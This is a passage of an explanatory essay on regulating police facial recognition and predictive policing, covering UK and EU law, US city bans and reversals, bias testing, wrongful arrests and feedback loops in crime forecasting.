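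The British government now plans a law of its own. *Stronger laws for police using facial recognition technology* (Home Office, 2026) proposes that an independent watchdog could seek a court injunction against forces that break the rules, and that police could use the technology only when they believe wanted people "could be present in an area". That condition excludes very little, because if one person in 10,000 is wanted, a random crowd of 50,000 has a 99% chance of containing at least one. The EU's festival example would meet the British condition, though the use would also have to be proportionate to be legal.

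The details could make the British plan stricter. William Webster, the Biometrics and Surveillance Camera Commissioner, supports the plan in his *Commissioner's statement on facial recognition consultation response* (2026), but asks how police will measure necessity and proportionality, and whether the watchdog will have enough money. The government had not yet introduced the bill in Parliament when he wrote in mid-November.

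The technology has spread beyond criminal policing, an example of function creep. The Home Office has set out how officials may use live recognition for administrative immigration enforcement, according to The Dispute Index's *Home Office defends immigration facial recognition; groups object* (2026). The campaign group the3million warns that mistakes in immigration records could wrongly flag people even when the face match is correct. The EU's ban might not prevent this use either. It covers criminal offences and threats to public security, and the European Commission treats purely administrative searches for missing people as outside it. The same reasoning could exempt a search for people who have overstayed a visa.

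### Regulated use or a full ban

The Home Office bases its case for regulated use mainly on the people police have caught. The Croydon arrests included suspects wanted for rape and kidnapping, and recorded crime in the area fell by 10.5% from the previous year. Some of those suspects might have stayed free for years without the cameras. But the Home Office doesn't say how many of them police would have found by other means, or how much crime fell in similar areas without cameras, so the benefit of live recognition over ordinary policing is uncertain.

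Its figures also show that police at the 2026 Notting Hill Carnival used facial recognition to stop 86 registered sex offenders and arrested seven for breaching their conditions. The other 79 were not false alerts, since the system had recognised them correctly, but police found no reason to arrest them. Many people will think that catching the seven justified stopping the others, but we can't judge that from an error rate.

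In Britain's consultation, the data-protection regulator, the ICO, supported responsible police use of facial recognition with effective safeguards (*Information Commissioner's response to Home Office Consultation on a new legal framework*, 2026). The civil-liberties group Liberty asked for a model inspired by the AI Act, with a short list of permitted purposes and independent authorisation. Statewatch went further, calling for prohibition in most cases (*Submission to Home Office consultation on a new legal framework*).

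The EU's data-protection authorities had rejected the permit model before it became law. In June 2021 the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the national authorities, and the European Data Protection Supervisor issued a joint opinion on the draft Act. They called for a ban on the automated recognition of faces, voices, gait and other human features in publicly accessible spaces, by anyone and for any purpose. They argued that people would otherwise lose their anonymity in public, and that identifying protesters afterwards could deter protest as much as identifying them live. They also expected there would almost always be enough suspects at large to justify continuous scanning.

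Requiring a specific target answers the last objection well, provided that judges enforce the requirement. The point about recordings has no comparable answer, and the dispute in Hungary suggests that the data-protection authorities were right to raise it. But a full ban would also stop police from using live facial recognition to find a kidnapped child in a railway station, so a narrow exception seems easier to defend than none, as long as it stays narrow. The AI Act requires the European Commission to publish annual reports on live identification, based on national figures for how many requests judges and other authorities approved or rejected. If they approve almost every request, the exception will have become the continuous scanning that the data-protection authorities predicted.

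## Facial recognition bans and moratoria in the United States

The EU's ban on facial recognition covers only live identification. American cities have also banned the after-the-fact searches that US police mostly use, in which an officer compares a picture of an unknown suspect with a database of mugshots or driving-licence photos. San Francisco passed the first of these bans in May 2019. About 18 cities had one by the end of 2020, according to Biometric Update's *US cities weigh value of facial recognition for police*, and five more followed in 2021. No city added one in 2022 or 2023, and some repealed theirs.

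### What San Francisco, Portland and Madison forbade

The San Francisco Board of Supervisors' *Administrative Code* (2019) forbids city departments from obtaining, keeping, accessing or using face recognition, or any information that comes from it. The board adopted the ban because it expected the technology to "exacerbate racial injustice" and threaten people's ability to live free of constant government monitoring.

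Aaron Peskin, who wrote San Francisco's ordinance, argued that face recognition is dangerous both when it makes mistakes and when it works. According to VentureBeat's *San Francisco first in nation to ban facial recognition software* (2019), he cited an American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) test in which Amazon's software wrongly matched 28 members of Congress to criminals, and China's use of face recognition to track Uighurs. Mehrotra (2019), in *San Francisco Bans Facial-Recognition Tools for Its Police and Other City Departments*, traces the ordinance to the false arrest of Denise Green, whose car a licence-plate reader had mistaken for a stolen one.

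The ordinance defined face recognition as any automated or semi-automated process that helps to identify or verify a person by their face. That includes unlocking a phone by face, so the city's own phones were in violation. In December 2019 the board amended the ordinance to let departments keep devices whose built-in face recognition cannot be deleted, provided nobody uses it. The Congressional Research Service's *Facial Recognition Technology* (2026) suggests that Congress, which has not yet set a national rule, choose its definition with this problem in mind.

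Portland, Oregon, went further in September 2020 by banning private businesses as well as city departments from using face recognition in places open to the public, such as shops and restaurants. The Markup's *Police Say They Can Use Facial Recognition, Despite Bans* reports that Amazon spent $12,000 lobbying the city, and that bankers wanted an exception so they could give police evidence of robberies. Campaigners replied that businesses often have more reason than police to watch people, and can keep the data forever. The city made an exception only for uses needed to comply with other laws. People harmed by a violation can sue the business for at least $1,000 a day, so enforcement doesn't depend on the city.

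Madison, Wisconsin, passed a much weaker ban that December, by 17 votes to two. It exempts police investigations of human trafficking, according to The Daily Cardinal's *Madison City Council passes ban on facial recognition technology* (2020). A police spokesman told The Markup that officers could also use matches that businesses gave them.

| | San Francisco | Portland | Madison |
|---|---|---|---|
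| City police | Banned | Banned | Banned, except in trafficking cases |
| Private businesses | Not covered | Banned in places open to the public | Not covered |
| Other main exceptions | Matches that nobody asked for; federally regulated parts of the airport and port | Uses needed to comply with other laws | Matches supplied by businesses, according to police |

### Error and power

The two reasons for these bans would justify different laws. The concern that the software makes more mistakes with some groups supports a moratorium, because a city could permit the software once mistakes are rare enough. The concern about the power police gain from software that works supports a permanent ban, since greater accuracy would add to that power.

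Woodrow Hartzog, a law professor, and Evan Selinger, a philosopher, made the argument from power in their 2018 essay *Facial Recognition Is the Perfect Tool for Oppression*. People can't easily hide or change their faces. Governments already hold millions of named photographs in licence and passport records, and software can search footage from existing cameras. Most people used to have some obscurity in public, because a stranger who saw them enter a clinic or join a march would need time and money to find out who they were. Face recognition removes most of that time and expense. In a statement published by the ACLU of Northern California, the campaigners behind San Francisco's ordinance similarly called face surveillance "incompatible with a healthy democracy".

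Hartzog and Selinger wanted a complete ban instead of rules on consent or warrants. They expected that under such rules institutions would install the technology, people would get used to it, and the rules would then loosen. This prediction could be wrong, since American police have kept fingerprint databases for a century without fingerprinting every passer-by. But fingerprints are much harder to collect than images of faces. Grother (2026) notes in *Face Recognition* that anyone can photograph a face in public or copy one from social media, whereas a fingerprint requires a mark on a surface or a close-range photograph.

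### What the tests of bias measured

The best-known figures on bias come from *Gender Shades* (2018), which tested software that guesses whether a face is a man's or a woman's, not face recognition. Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru ran 1,270 photographs of members of parliament from three African and three European countries through three companies' software and counted the errors by skin tone and sex. The software was wrong about at most 0.8% of lighter-skinned men but up to 34.7% of darker-skinned women.

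The Federation of American Scientists' *Face Recognition Performance, Bias, and the Limits of Technical Fixes* points out that guessing someone's sex is a different task from recognising them. Campaigners did not always make this distinction. When Minneapolis was considering a ban, the ACLU of Minnesota presented both numbers as error rates for facial recognition.

In 2019 the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal agency that tests facial recognition software, published a study of 189 algorithms from 99 developers. It used about 18 million photographs, according to Scientific American's *How NIST Tested Facial Recognition Algorithms for Racial Bias*. Because each algorithm scores similarity on its own scale, NIST chose a threshold for each one that gave white men a fixed rate of false matches, such as one in 10,000. It then measured the false match rate for other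 groups at the same threshold, as Privacy SOS explains. Some algorithms falsely matched people in other groups up to 100 times as often. But the Security Industry Association's *What NIST Data Shows About Facial Recognition and Demographics* stresses that the most accurate algorithms showed "undetectable" differences between groups.

The software has improved a lot since then. According to the Federation of American Scientists, the best system in March 2026 missed one true match in 500 when comparing mugshots at a setting that allows one false match in a million. The gaps between demographic groups have not closed as much. Among the ten top-performing systems, false matches were on average about 23 times as common for West Africans as for Eastern Europeans, and 4.6 times as common for women as for men. Mislabelled photographs and small samples may exaggerate some of these ratios. The chief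 scientist of one leading company told the Federation that his firm finds a gap of about 1.5 times between racial groups in practice.

Defenders of the technology prefer to compare absolute rates. The Bipartisan Policy Center's *Face Recognition Technology Accuracy and Performance* accepts that the ratios are often above 100 but notes that the differences are often below one percentage point. Such differences matter more when there are more comparisons. Grother, who works at NIST, reports that one current algorithm, tested on men aged 20 to 35, falsely matched two men from the same Eastern European country at most about once in 24,000 comparisons, and two from the same West African country up to once in 1,550. At those rates, police comparing a suspect with a million other men from his own country could expect about 42 false matches for the Eastern European and about 645 for the West African.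 A stricter threshold would reduce both numbers but miss more culprits.

### How wrongful arrests happen

Police photographs are often much worse than the ones in NIST's tests. The Federation of American Scientists reports that the best system for mugshots misses one match in 500, but misses about one in 30 when it compares pictures from a kiosk with visa photos, and even the kiosk pictures are better than most security footage. Low resolution can cause false matches too. Grother shows that reducing a picture to 32 by 24 pixels can give two different people a high similarity score.

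Police searches can also produce a list made up entirely of the wrong people. Grother distinguishes systems that report a match only above a threshold from those that help an investigation by listing the most similar faces for a person to review, however low their scores. Greater accuracy can't prevent the second kind from listing only the wrong people when the culprit isn't in the database.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the culprit is in the database in 60 out of 100 searches, and that the software ranks him first in 95% of those 60. The top face is then the right one in 57 searches and the wrong one in 43. Even perfect software would be right in only 60, because the culprit is not in the database in the other 40. In those 40 searches it would rank an innocent person first, who would look much like the culprit because the software ranks faces by resemblance.

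This makes some of the usual checks unreliable. *More than a dozen wrongful arrests*, by Yu and Wessler, reports at least seven known cases in which police put the person the software suggested into a photo line-up, and a witness picked that person, who was innocent but resembled the culprit. In other cases the only check was an officer's judgment that the two pictures looked alike. Police also ignored obvious contrary evidence. Detroit officers arrested Porcha Woodruff for a carjacking when she was eight months pregnant, although the footage showed that the suspect was not pregnant. New York police arrested Trevis Williams, who was eight inches taller and 70 pounds heavier than the suspect.

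The ACLU knew of 15 such arrests by June 2026, as it reported in *Florida Man Sues Police Over Wrongful Arrest* (2026). Some of those arrested spent months in jail. One of them, Angela Lipps, was babysitting in Tennessee when US Marshals arrested her at gunpoint for a fraud in North Dakota. She has sued the city of Fargo and a detective for $10 million, according to TechSpot's *Grandmother jailed for six months after facial recognition mistake* (2026).

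Fifteen is small next to the 2,878 arrests that New York police made with facial recognition in its first five years of use. But it is a minimum, because many defendants never learn that police used the technology on them. The Markup cites arrest reports in Miami that mentioned only "investigative means".

Most of the people wrongly arrested were Black, including nearly all of those in the seven cases Wessler counted in an earlier article. Later cases include several white people. Biometric Update's *Wrongful arrest based on false FRT match sparks lawsuit from Florida man* suggests that more such cases could weaken the claim that the software is biased but increase public anger about it. The cases involving white people also suggest that equal error rates across racial groups would not be enough, because police can jail someone of any race on a bad lead.

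### Reversals in Virginia, New Orleans and California

In 2021 Virginia barred local police from using facial recognition unless the state legislature specifically authorised it. A year later the legislature replaced the ban with a list of permitted uses. Reuters' *U.S. cities are backing off banning facial recognition as crime rises* attributed this and similar moves to a surge in crime and more lobbying by developers.

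Virginia's new law also allows police to use only software that has found at least 98% of true matches in a NIST test and shows minimal differences in performance between demographic groups. The 98% threshold does not limit how often the software picks out the wrong person. According to the Federation of American Scientists, these false matches vary much more between groups than missed matches, which vary fairly little. Protection against bias therefore depends on the word "minimal", which the law does not define with a number.

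New Orleans banned facial recognition in 2020, but the city council voted four to two in July 2022 to loosen the ban. Police may now request a search when they investigate violent crimes, according to Police Magazine's *New Orleans Council Approves Police Use of Facial Recognition* (2022). The city had the highest murder rate in the country in the first half of 2022. Security Journal Americas' *Facial recognition ban reversed by New Orleans City Council* reports that the mayor backed the change.

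The first results were poor. Between October 2022 and July 2023, police made 15 requests, all to identify Black people. They cancelled one, and the department refused another because it broke the policy. The other 13 searches produced five possible identities, two of them wrong, and no arrests. Thirteen searches are too few to show how useful the technology is, but they are not evidence that lifting the ban would quickly reduce violent crime.

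California's legislature passed a three-year moratorium on face recognition in police body cameras. It gave the same two reasons as San Francisco, and compared scanning everyone an officer meets to making them all show identification. The moratorium expired on 1 January 2023, after an attempt to extend it failed. Because it had an end date, its defenders needed to win a vote to keep it, whereas in Virginia supporters of police use had needed to win a vote to end the ban. California's restriction lapsed without the legislature deciding that the software had become accurate or that surveillance was no longer a danger.

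Virginia's new law addresses concerns about errors only by requiring a test that vendors can pass. It does somewhat more to address concerns about the power the technology gives police, though in a narrower form than before, because it still forbids them to track people live in public. New Orleans also kept a limit, allowing searches only for violent crimes.

### Which bans stand in 2026

Yu and Wessler count more than 20 cities and other jurisdictions that still ban police from using facial recognition. San Francisco is one of them. In March 2024 its voters allowed police to try new surveillance technology for up to a year before submitting a policy to the Board of Supervisors for approval, but the city's ban on police use of facial recognition stayed in force.

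The most notable new restriction on police use of facial recognition came from Milwaukee's own police department. In February 2026, more than 60 people attended a meeting of the city's Fire and Police Commission, where they learned that police had kept using the software while a policy on it was still in draft. The department had also been discussing a deal to hand over 2.5 million jail and booking photos in return for access. Many speakers said they feared what the federal government, which was using facial recognition in its immigration crackdown, might do with the city's data. The police chief announced a ban less than a day later (Holmes, 2026, *Public outcry over facial recognition technology leads Milwaukee police to ban it*).

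Milwaukee's police department still thought the software useful but said that public trust was "far more valuable". The police union objected that the decision risked shifting danger onto residents and officers. The ban amounts to a moratorium, since the department intends to finish its policy. It is also weaker than an ordinance because the chief can withdraw it.

Other recent decisions have been mixed. Syracuse's council voted in 2026 to ban biometric surveillance in most businesses, after it emerged that the grocery chain Wegmans was using it in New York City. Banks are exempt, according to Central Current. In California, Fresno's council supported facial recognition at City Hall in a *Resolution* (2026) that also told the city attorney to seek a court order.

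### Getting someone else to run the search

A city can control only its own employees, and other agencies and businesses nearby are free to use the software. In 2021 The Markup reviewed 17 local bans, and officials in six of the cities acknowledged loopholes that let police use facial recognition matches made by others. Pittsburgh's ordinance exempts databases and technology run by other government bodies. In Easthampton, Massachusetts, police said they could accept matches from other forces but not from businesses. In nearby Northampton, the police chief said both were allowed. An ACLU lawyer disagreed, because Northampton's ban forbids officers to spend any working time on facial recognition.

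San Francisco's ordinance allows departments to receive information from face recognition only if they didn't ask for it and they keep a record of receiving it. In 2020 the city's police sent out a bulletin asking for help identifying a man suspected of firing a gun. A regional intelligence centre, which runs a face search whenever it receives such a request, replied with a name. The police hadn't explicitly asked for a face search, and they said several officers had already recognised the man. City officials insisted that the ban ruled out using the match, and the department then said it would not use such identifications in future.

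The ordinance now refers to face recognition on "City-issued" software or devices, so a lawyer could argue that it doesn't cover a search on another agency's computer.

Later reporting found that officers had asked for searches directly. The Washington Post reported in 2024 that police in Austin, Texas, had received the results of at least 13 face searches from a neighbouring force since their city's ban in 2020. San Francisco police had requested at least five searches from outside agencies, and none produced a match.

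A city council can close this loophole in law, but enforcement is difficult. Minneapolis, which banned the technology in 2021, also forbids its police to use the county sheriff's system or to ask the sheriff to run searches on their behalf. The police had used that system 237 times in five years, according to Biometric Update's *Minneapolis passes restrictions on facial recognition use by local police*. An ACLU official in Massachusetts told The Markup that police may struggle to find out whether a tip came from face recognition, and a tip that contains only a name doesn't show how the sender found it.

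In New Orleans, a private organisation undermined a ban that the city had already loosened. The Washington Post reported in 2025 that a local non-profit, Project NOLA, had been running a network of cameras that compared passers-by with a watchlist and sent alerts to police officers' phones. The 2022 ordinance allowed police to search for particular suspects in violent crimes, but not to scan the streets for anyone on a list. The police superintendent paused the alerts in April 2025 while the department reviewed whether they were legal.

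### What a ban costs in unsolved crime

Researchers have studied cities that adopted facial recognition more than cities that banned it. In the journal *Cities* (2024), Thaddeus Johnson and colleagues used data from 268 American cities between 1997 and 2020 to compare changes in violent crime after police adopted the technology with changes in cities that had not adopted it. Adoption was followed by lower rates of homicide and violent felonies, and racial gaps in arrests for violence did not widen. A 2022 study by Johnson's team had found that the use of facial recognition was associated with a larger gap between Black and white arrest rates.

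Police forces that buy facial recognition may also buy other technology or change how they investigate, and a comparison between cities can't fully separate those effects. The data also end in 2020, when most bans were new or not yet in force.

The small number of searches is another reason to doubt that local bans have a large effect on overall crime. Minneapolis police used the county's system less than once a week, and New Orleans police ran fewer than two searches a month. A ban could still leave a serious crime unsolved. Milwaukee police told city officials that face searches had helped to identify suspects in shootings and sexual assaults. But when the ACLU of Wisconsin obtained records for 16 cases the police had cited, the reports in a handful of them didn't mention the technology. It is hard to tell from such records whether detectives would have found the suspects anyway.

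### Corroboration, warrants and audits instead of a ban

The known wrongful arrests followed from what officers did with a match, so a legislature could regulate how police use matches instead of banning the searches. Under a settlement with Robert Williams, whom Detroit police had wrongly arrested, officers there may no longer seek an arrest warrant based only on a facial recognition lead and a photo line-up. Indiana has put a similar protection into law.

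Courts may also bar arrests based only on a face match. In Kentucky, a detective arrested Alain Vizcay Osorio for cheque fraud in 2024, allegedly based only on such a match. In November 2026 a federal judge let Osorio's lawsuit proceed and wrote that the Constitution forbids arrests based on "nothing more than an uncorroborated conclusion by AI", according to ID Tech's *Judge Lets Wrongful-Arrest Suit Over Face Recognition Match Proceed* (2026). The judge also refused, at that stage, to grant the detective qualified immunity, which protects officials from paying damages unless they have violated a clearly established right.

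Supporters of bans reply that police already had such rules and ignored them. According to the lawsuit, the Kentucky detective's own department treated a match only as a lead. Having a person check the match isn't enough either. The Federation of American Scientists notes that the software is often better than people at comparing faces and makes its mistakes on the hardest pictures. Audits depend on records, and Milwaukee police began logging their searches only in 2024.

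A rule in a police manual is therefore a weak safeguard. A law would be a stronger one if it required officers to have evidence that doesn't depend on the suspect's appearance, such as fingerprints or proof of where the suspect was, and to tell the judge how they first identified the suspect. Such a law would probably have prevented most of the known wrongful arrests.

A duty to check face matches might have worked better than some of the bans. Kimberlee Williams, who lived in Oklahoma, spent six months in jail over bank frauds in Maryland. A bank's investigator had sent a picture of the suspect to a mailing list, and somebody on the list ran a face search and replied with her name. A duty to check whether Williams had been in Maryland would have stopped the detectives from using the match, but a ban like Madison's would not, because police there read it as allowing matches from businesses.

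Corroboration does not, however, protect a protester whom police identify correctly and never arrest. Addressing the argument from power requires limits on the search itself, such as requiring a warrant before police compare a suspect's picture with a database. A judge would then have to find good reason to connect the person in the picture with a crime, which would prevent police from identifying everyone at a march just because they were there. Hartzog and Selinger would answer that the databases and cameras would remain, and that a later legislature could drop the requirement. That is true, but legislatures can drop bans just as quickly, as happened in Virginia and New Orleans.

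Warrants work much less well for live scanning, because police have no reason to suspect nearly all of the people who walk past the camera. In 2023, Montana's legislature banned continuous facial surveillance and required a warrant for most other facial recognition searches by police. That division fits the American evidence better than a complete ban, provided the warrant rule also covers searches that police ask others to run.

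## Bans on predictive policing

Several American cities that restricted facial recognition in 2020 and 2021 restricted predictive policing in the same ordinances. Police can usually find out whether a face match is correct. A burglary forecast is harder to check because it gives only a probability, and because sending officers to the predicted location may change both whether the burglary happens and whether anyone records it.

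### From crime records to a map or a score

The best-known place-based system is PredPol, whose makers renamed it Geolitica in 2021. It used only the type, place, date and time of past crimes. Mohler, Short and colleagues (2015), in *Randomized controlled field trials of predictive policing*, describe how police in Los Angeles turned these records into patrols. The software divided the city into squares 150 metres wide. At four every morning it estimated the current rate of crime in each square from the previous 365 days of records:

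λ(t) = μ + Σ θω e^(−ω(t − tᵢ))

Here μ is the square's usual rate of crime, tᵢ are the times of past crimes, θ is the average number of further crimes that each crime sets off, and ω measures how fast that effect fades. The sum adds a temporary increase for each past crime, because burglars and car thieves often strike again nearby soon afterwards. The idea comes from models of earthquake aftershocks.

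As an invented example, suppose a square normally has 0.02 burglaries a day, θ is 0.2 and ω is 0.1. One burglary then doubles the rate to 0.04, and half of the increase disappears within a week. The software ranked all the squares and put the top 20 on a map. Commanders printed the map for each shift and told officers to spend their spare time in those squares.

A person-based system scores individuals instead. In 2013 Chicago's police had a "heat list" of about 400 people whom they expected, based on arrests and locations, to be involved in violence. When people asked about mistakes, the police would say only that the program considered whether someone's criminal "trend line" was rising, whether they had been shot before and whether they had ever been arrested on weapons charges, according to *Private Accountability in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Robert McDaniel, a 22-year-old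 with no violent criminal record, was on the list, and a police commander came to his home to warn him not to commit any more crimes, according to Lum and Isaac's *To predict and serve?* (2016).

### Two districts with the same amount of crime

Police records contain crimes that residents report and crimes that officers discover. Suppose two districts have equal amounts of crime, but past records list 60 crimes in district A and 40 in district B, perhaps because officers used to spend more time in A. The police have 100 patrols a year, and each patrol finds one crime wherever it goes.

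If the police assign patrols in proportion to recorded crime, they send 60 to A and find 60 crimes, and send 40 to B and find 40. The totals are then 120 and 80, so A still has 60% of recorded crime. This share stays the same every year, so each year's results seem to confirm the forecast. If the police instead send all their patrols to the district with the most recorded crime, A's share rises to 80% after one year and 87% after two.

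*Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign, Friedler and colleagues, 2017) proved a version of this in which chance decides where each patrol goes and what it finds. If two districts have equal crime, the system settles on a split that depends on the old records and on luck. But if a patrol has a 10% chance of finding a crime in one district and 11% in the other, the system eventually sends every patrol to the second district, even though it started by dividing them in proportion to the records.

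Crime reports from residents limit this effect because they don't depend on where police patrol. With the drug crime rates that Ensign and colleagues used for Oakland, California, their formula assigns about 60% of patrols to a district with 57% of the crime, if residents report crime accurately and the system gives reported and discovered crimes equal weight. Their simulation of PredPol itself remained prone to runaway feedback even with many reported crimes. Still, the problem should be greatest for offences such as drug possession, which police mostly discover themselves, and smaller for burglary and car theft, which victims mostly report.

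### Does a correction remove the case for a ban?

Ensign and colleagues propose giving less weight to crimes found where police patrol more. In the example, 60 crimes found with 60% of the patrols count as 60 ÷ 0.6 = 100, and 40 found with 40% count as 40 ÷ 0.4 = 100. The new records then show equal crime, and the gap in the old records matters less every year.

| District A's share of recorded crime | At the start | After 1 year | After 2 years | After 5 years |
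|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patrols follow the records | 60% | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| All patrols go to the top district | 60% | 80% | 87% | 93% |
| Patrols follow corrected records | 60% | 53% | 52% | 51% |

Police could get the same result on average by deleting records at random. If 90% of patrols go to A, police would delete 90% of the records of crimes that patrols discover there and 10% of those from B. They can do this without changing the software or knowing how it works. When Ensign and colleagues tried it in simulations, PredPol's forecasts still fluctuated, but around the true crime rates.

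A legislature that objected only to runaway feedback could therefore require the correction instead of banning the tools. But police can't apply it unless they know where their officers have been. When journalists asked 38 American police departments for those records, only Plainfield, New Jersey, supplied enough to analyse, according to The Markup's *Predictive Policing Software Terrible At Predicting Crimes* (2023). One other supplied a day or two of records, and the rest said that they didn't have the data or that it wasn't public. The correction also fails if no patrols go to B, because there are no discoveries to weight.

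The correction also assumes that patrols find crime at its true rate, which is a harder problem. If officers in A search twice as many people per hour as officers in B, they will find more drugs in A even if drug crime is equally common in both, and the correction won't remove that difference from the records. Ensign and colleagues accept that their solution might not work in those conditions. The correction therefore weakens the case for a permanent ban based on feedback, but it supports a conditional ban on forecasts by police forces that don't log their patrols and searches.

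### Bias in Oakland and elsewhere

Lum and Isaac tested PredPol's published algorithm on Oakland's police records. Using a synthetic population of the city and a national health survey, they estimated that drug use was spread fairly evenly across Oakland. But police had made about 200 times as many drug arrests in two mainly non-white, low-income areas as in the rest of the city. They then ran the algorithm for every day of 2011 to see which places it would have flagged. It would have targeted Black residents at about twice the rate of white residents, although the two groups used drugs at similar rates.

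In a second simulation, the researchers assumed that officers found 20% more crime wherever the software sent them. When the researchers fed those crimes back into the software, it gave an increasingly high probability that most crime was in the places it had already chosen.

Mic's *Crime-prediction tool PredPol amplifies racially biased policing, study shows* reported PredPol's reply that it did not forecast drug crimes because police can enforce drug laws selectively. The reply is a good answer to the charge that the company's customers were doing what the simulation did. But PredPol also conceded the main point, that forecasts from selective records are biased, and its approach lets the vendor and the police choose which crimes to forecast.

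In 2021 The Markup analysed PredPol forecasts that police in 38 jurisdictions had received, and found that they disproportionately directed patrols to low-income, Black and Latino neighbourhoods. In the 11 departments that supplied arrest data, however, arrest rates in the flagged places were the same on days with a forecast as on days without one. The Markup also reported that PredPol's founders had compared the software with human analysts in Los Angeles, and said that people of colour made up about the same share of those arrested in both cases. If so, the software may copy existing inequality without making it worse, and a ban that returns the job to analysts using the same records wouldn't reduce that inequality.

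*A Comparative Simulation Study of the Fairness and Accuracy of Predictive Policing* (2026), which used data from Baltimore, found that PredPol was generally fairer and more accurate on average than the alternatives. Its bias usually grew faster, although bias didn't grow in every scenario. Testing a system for fairness only when police buy it would therefore not be enough, since a system that passes in its first month might fail a year later.

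### Whether the forecasts reduce crime

The strongest evidence for predictive policing comes from a trial in Los Angeles by Mohler and colleagues. On each of 510 days in three police divisions, the software and a crime analyst each drew a map, and officers received one of the two at random. The maps looked the same, and nobody told the officers there were two kinds. In separate accuracy tests there and in Kent, England, the areas marked by the software captured 1.4 to 2.2 times as much crime as those marked by the analysts.

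Patrols guided by the software in Los Angeles reduced burglary and vehicle crime by an average of 7.4% for every 1,000 minutes officers spent in the boxes. The effect of patrols guided by analysts was less than half as large and not statistically significant. CrimeSolutions, the US Justice Department's database of evaluations, rates the approach "Promising". The trial measured crime across whole divisions, so burglars moving to the next street would not have counted as a reduction.

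Other trials have not always found the same result. R Street Institute's *What Works in American Policing Part 6* notes that some of the original trial's researchers had a stake in PredPol, and that a trial of another system by the research organisation RAND in Shreveport, Louisiana, found no meaningful fall in crime. In Pittsburgh, researchers divided each police zone in half and switched extra patrols between the halves each week. They told officers about forecast hot spots only in the half getting extra patrols. *Policing Chronic and Temporary Hot Spots of Violent Crime* (2020) reported less serious violence where the extra patrols went. But the other half got policing as usual, so the trial mainly tested extra patrols in places with a high risk of crime, and can't show how much the forecasts added to what a good analyst would have suggested.

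The Markup's study of Plainfield is the best-known evidence that the forecasts fail. The journalists compared 23,631 forecasts from 2018 with later crime reports, leaving out forecasts for places an officer had visited, since a patrol might have prevented the crime. A forecast counted as correct if a crime of the right type occurred in the right place during the right shift. Less than 0.5% were correct, with rates of 0.6% for robberies and assaults and 0.1% for burglaries.

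Those figures make the software look worse than it was. The police recorded only 336 crimes of the relevant types in that period, so if each crime could match only one prediction, at most 1.4% of the predictions could have been correct. The share of crimes that the software predicted is a more informative measure. The Markup's *How We Assessed the Accuracy of Predictive Policing Software* (2023) puts it at 34 of the 336, or 10%.

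Plainfield covers about six square miles, and by a rough calculation the forecasts for robbery and assault covered about 2% of it at any moment. Boxes placed at random would therefore have caught about 2% of those crimes, while the software caught 20 of 139, or 14%. For burglary, random boxes would have caught about 3% and the software caught about 7%. The forecasts were better than chance, but crime always clusters in a few places, and officers who work in a town know most of them. Plainfield's police had agreed to pay $20,500 for the first year of forecasts but said they never used them.

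A ban on place-based tools therefore gives up the software's advantage over an experienced analyst. That advantage appears modest in a large city with a lot of property crime, and close to zero in a town like Plainfield. Geolitica itself warned police in Elgin, Illinois, that its software might not be very effective in places with little crime.

### Treating people as suspects for what they may do

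In a 2016 study, Jessica Saunders and colleagues at RAND compared the 426 people on an early version of Chicago's list with similar people who were not on it. They found that being on the list made no difference to someone's chance of being shot, but people on it were more likely to be arrested for a shooting. The researchers suspected that detectives had used the list to find suspects after shootings, although its stated purpose was prevention. The police later scored almost 400,000 people before dropping the program in 2019. In January 2020, the city's inspector general criticised it for counting arrests that had never led to a conviction.

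The list may have caused some of the violence it was supposed to prevent. McDaniel told The Verge in 2021 that the police visits had made people in his neighbourhood suspect him of being an informant, and that he had since been shot twice. His account can't show how often this happened, but it is a reason to study how police use a score as well as how accurate the score is.

Better data could make such a list less biased and a better model could make it more accurate, but neither would answer the objection that police shouldn't treat people as suspects for things they haven't done. A forecast is based on what other people with a similar record went on to do. McDaniel had no way to disprove that kind of prediction, whereas he could have disproved an accusation about a past event.

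Defenders can reply that the law already acts on predictions about individuals. Judges refuse bail to people they think will offend again, and parole boards refuse to release prisoners for the same reason. But those people have been charged or convicted, and they get a hearing at which they can respond. The objection applies to surveillance, searches or detention based on a forecast alone, even if the forecast is accurate. It doesn't apply to a list used only to offer job training to people at risk of being shot, because that accuses nobody.

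This objection mostly doesn't apply to place-based systems, because their maps don't identify individuals. It does apply if officers treat someone's presence in a marked area as a reason to search them. *Negotiating Risk Boundaries in AI for Policing Through Mixed-Stakeholder Deliberation* (2026) puts hot-spot maps in the same category as systems that recommend whom to stop and search, and gives a knife-crime model from West Midlands Police in England as an example.

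### The city bans

In June 2020 Santa Cruz, California, where PredPol had its headquarters, became the first American city to ban predictive policing. Its police had been early customers of PredPol, but their chief suspended the software in 2017. The ordinance lets the city council approve a system later if it finds that the technology is supported by peer-reviewed research, protects civil rights and won't perpetuate bias. This makes it closer to a moratorium with conditions than to a permanent ban. The ordinance leaves the council to decide whether a list of future offenders could ever protect civil rights.

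Pittsburgh, New Orleans and Oakland passed restrictions over the next seven months, and their police also gave up little. New Orleans had ended a secretive arrangement with the data company Palantir in 2018, and Oakland's police had considered and rejected PredPol. Pittsburgh's mayor had suspended the city's hot-spot program before the results of the trial came out. The program had some evidence in its favour, but the public had not agreed to it. The city council then required its own approval for any such system.

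Banning a tool that police have already abandoned takes little away from them, and comparing crime figures from before and after the ban can't reveal what it achieved. The ban can still be useful, because a new police chief would need a public vote to bring the software back. Los Angeles ended its use of PredPol in 2020 without a ban, so a new chief there would face no such requirement.

It is also hard to define what these ordinances should ban, because the products have changed. Geolitica closed at the end of 2023. SoundThinking, the company behind the gunshot detector ShotSpotter, hired Geolitica's engineers and moved its customers to a platform for managing patrols, but said that it had not bought the crime-prediction code. Geolitica had already been offering cheaper versions that only showed where officers had been and let police choose their own patrol areas. A ban on any software that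 analyses the location of crime would cover those products and ordinary crime maps, while a ban only on "predictions" might miss a product whose output is labelled a risk map.

A broad definition of predictive policing could also stop useful work. Researchers in Newark, New Jersey, used crime forecasts based on land use and found that many serious assaults took place on vacant lots. A housing organisation then used the findings to decide where to build, and community groups turned other lots into well-lit green spaces. These changes reduced opportunities for crime without additional policing. A ban limited to using forecasts to direct patrols or stops would still allow such projects.

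### What "solely" permits in the EU

Unlike Santa Cruz's ban, Article 5(1)(d) of the AI Act leaves place-based tools legal. It forbids person-based tools only when the forecast is "based solely on" profiling someone or assessing their personality traits. Profiling here means the automated use of personal data to evaluate or predict things about someone, such as their behaviour or finances. The European Parliament and Council reasoned that people should be judged on what they have actually done.

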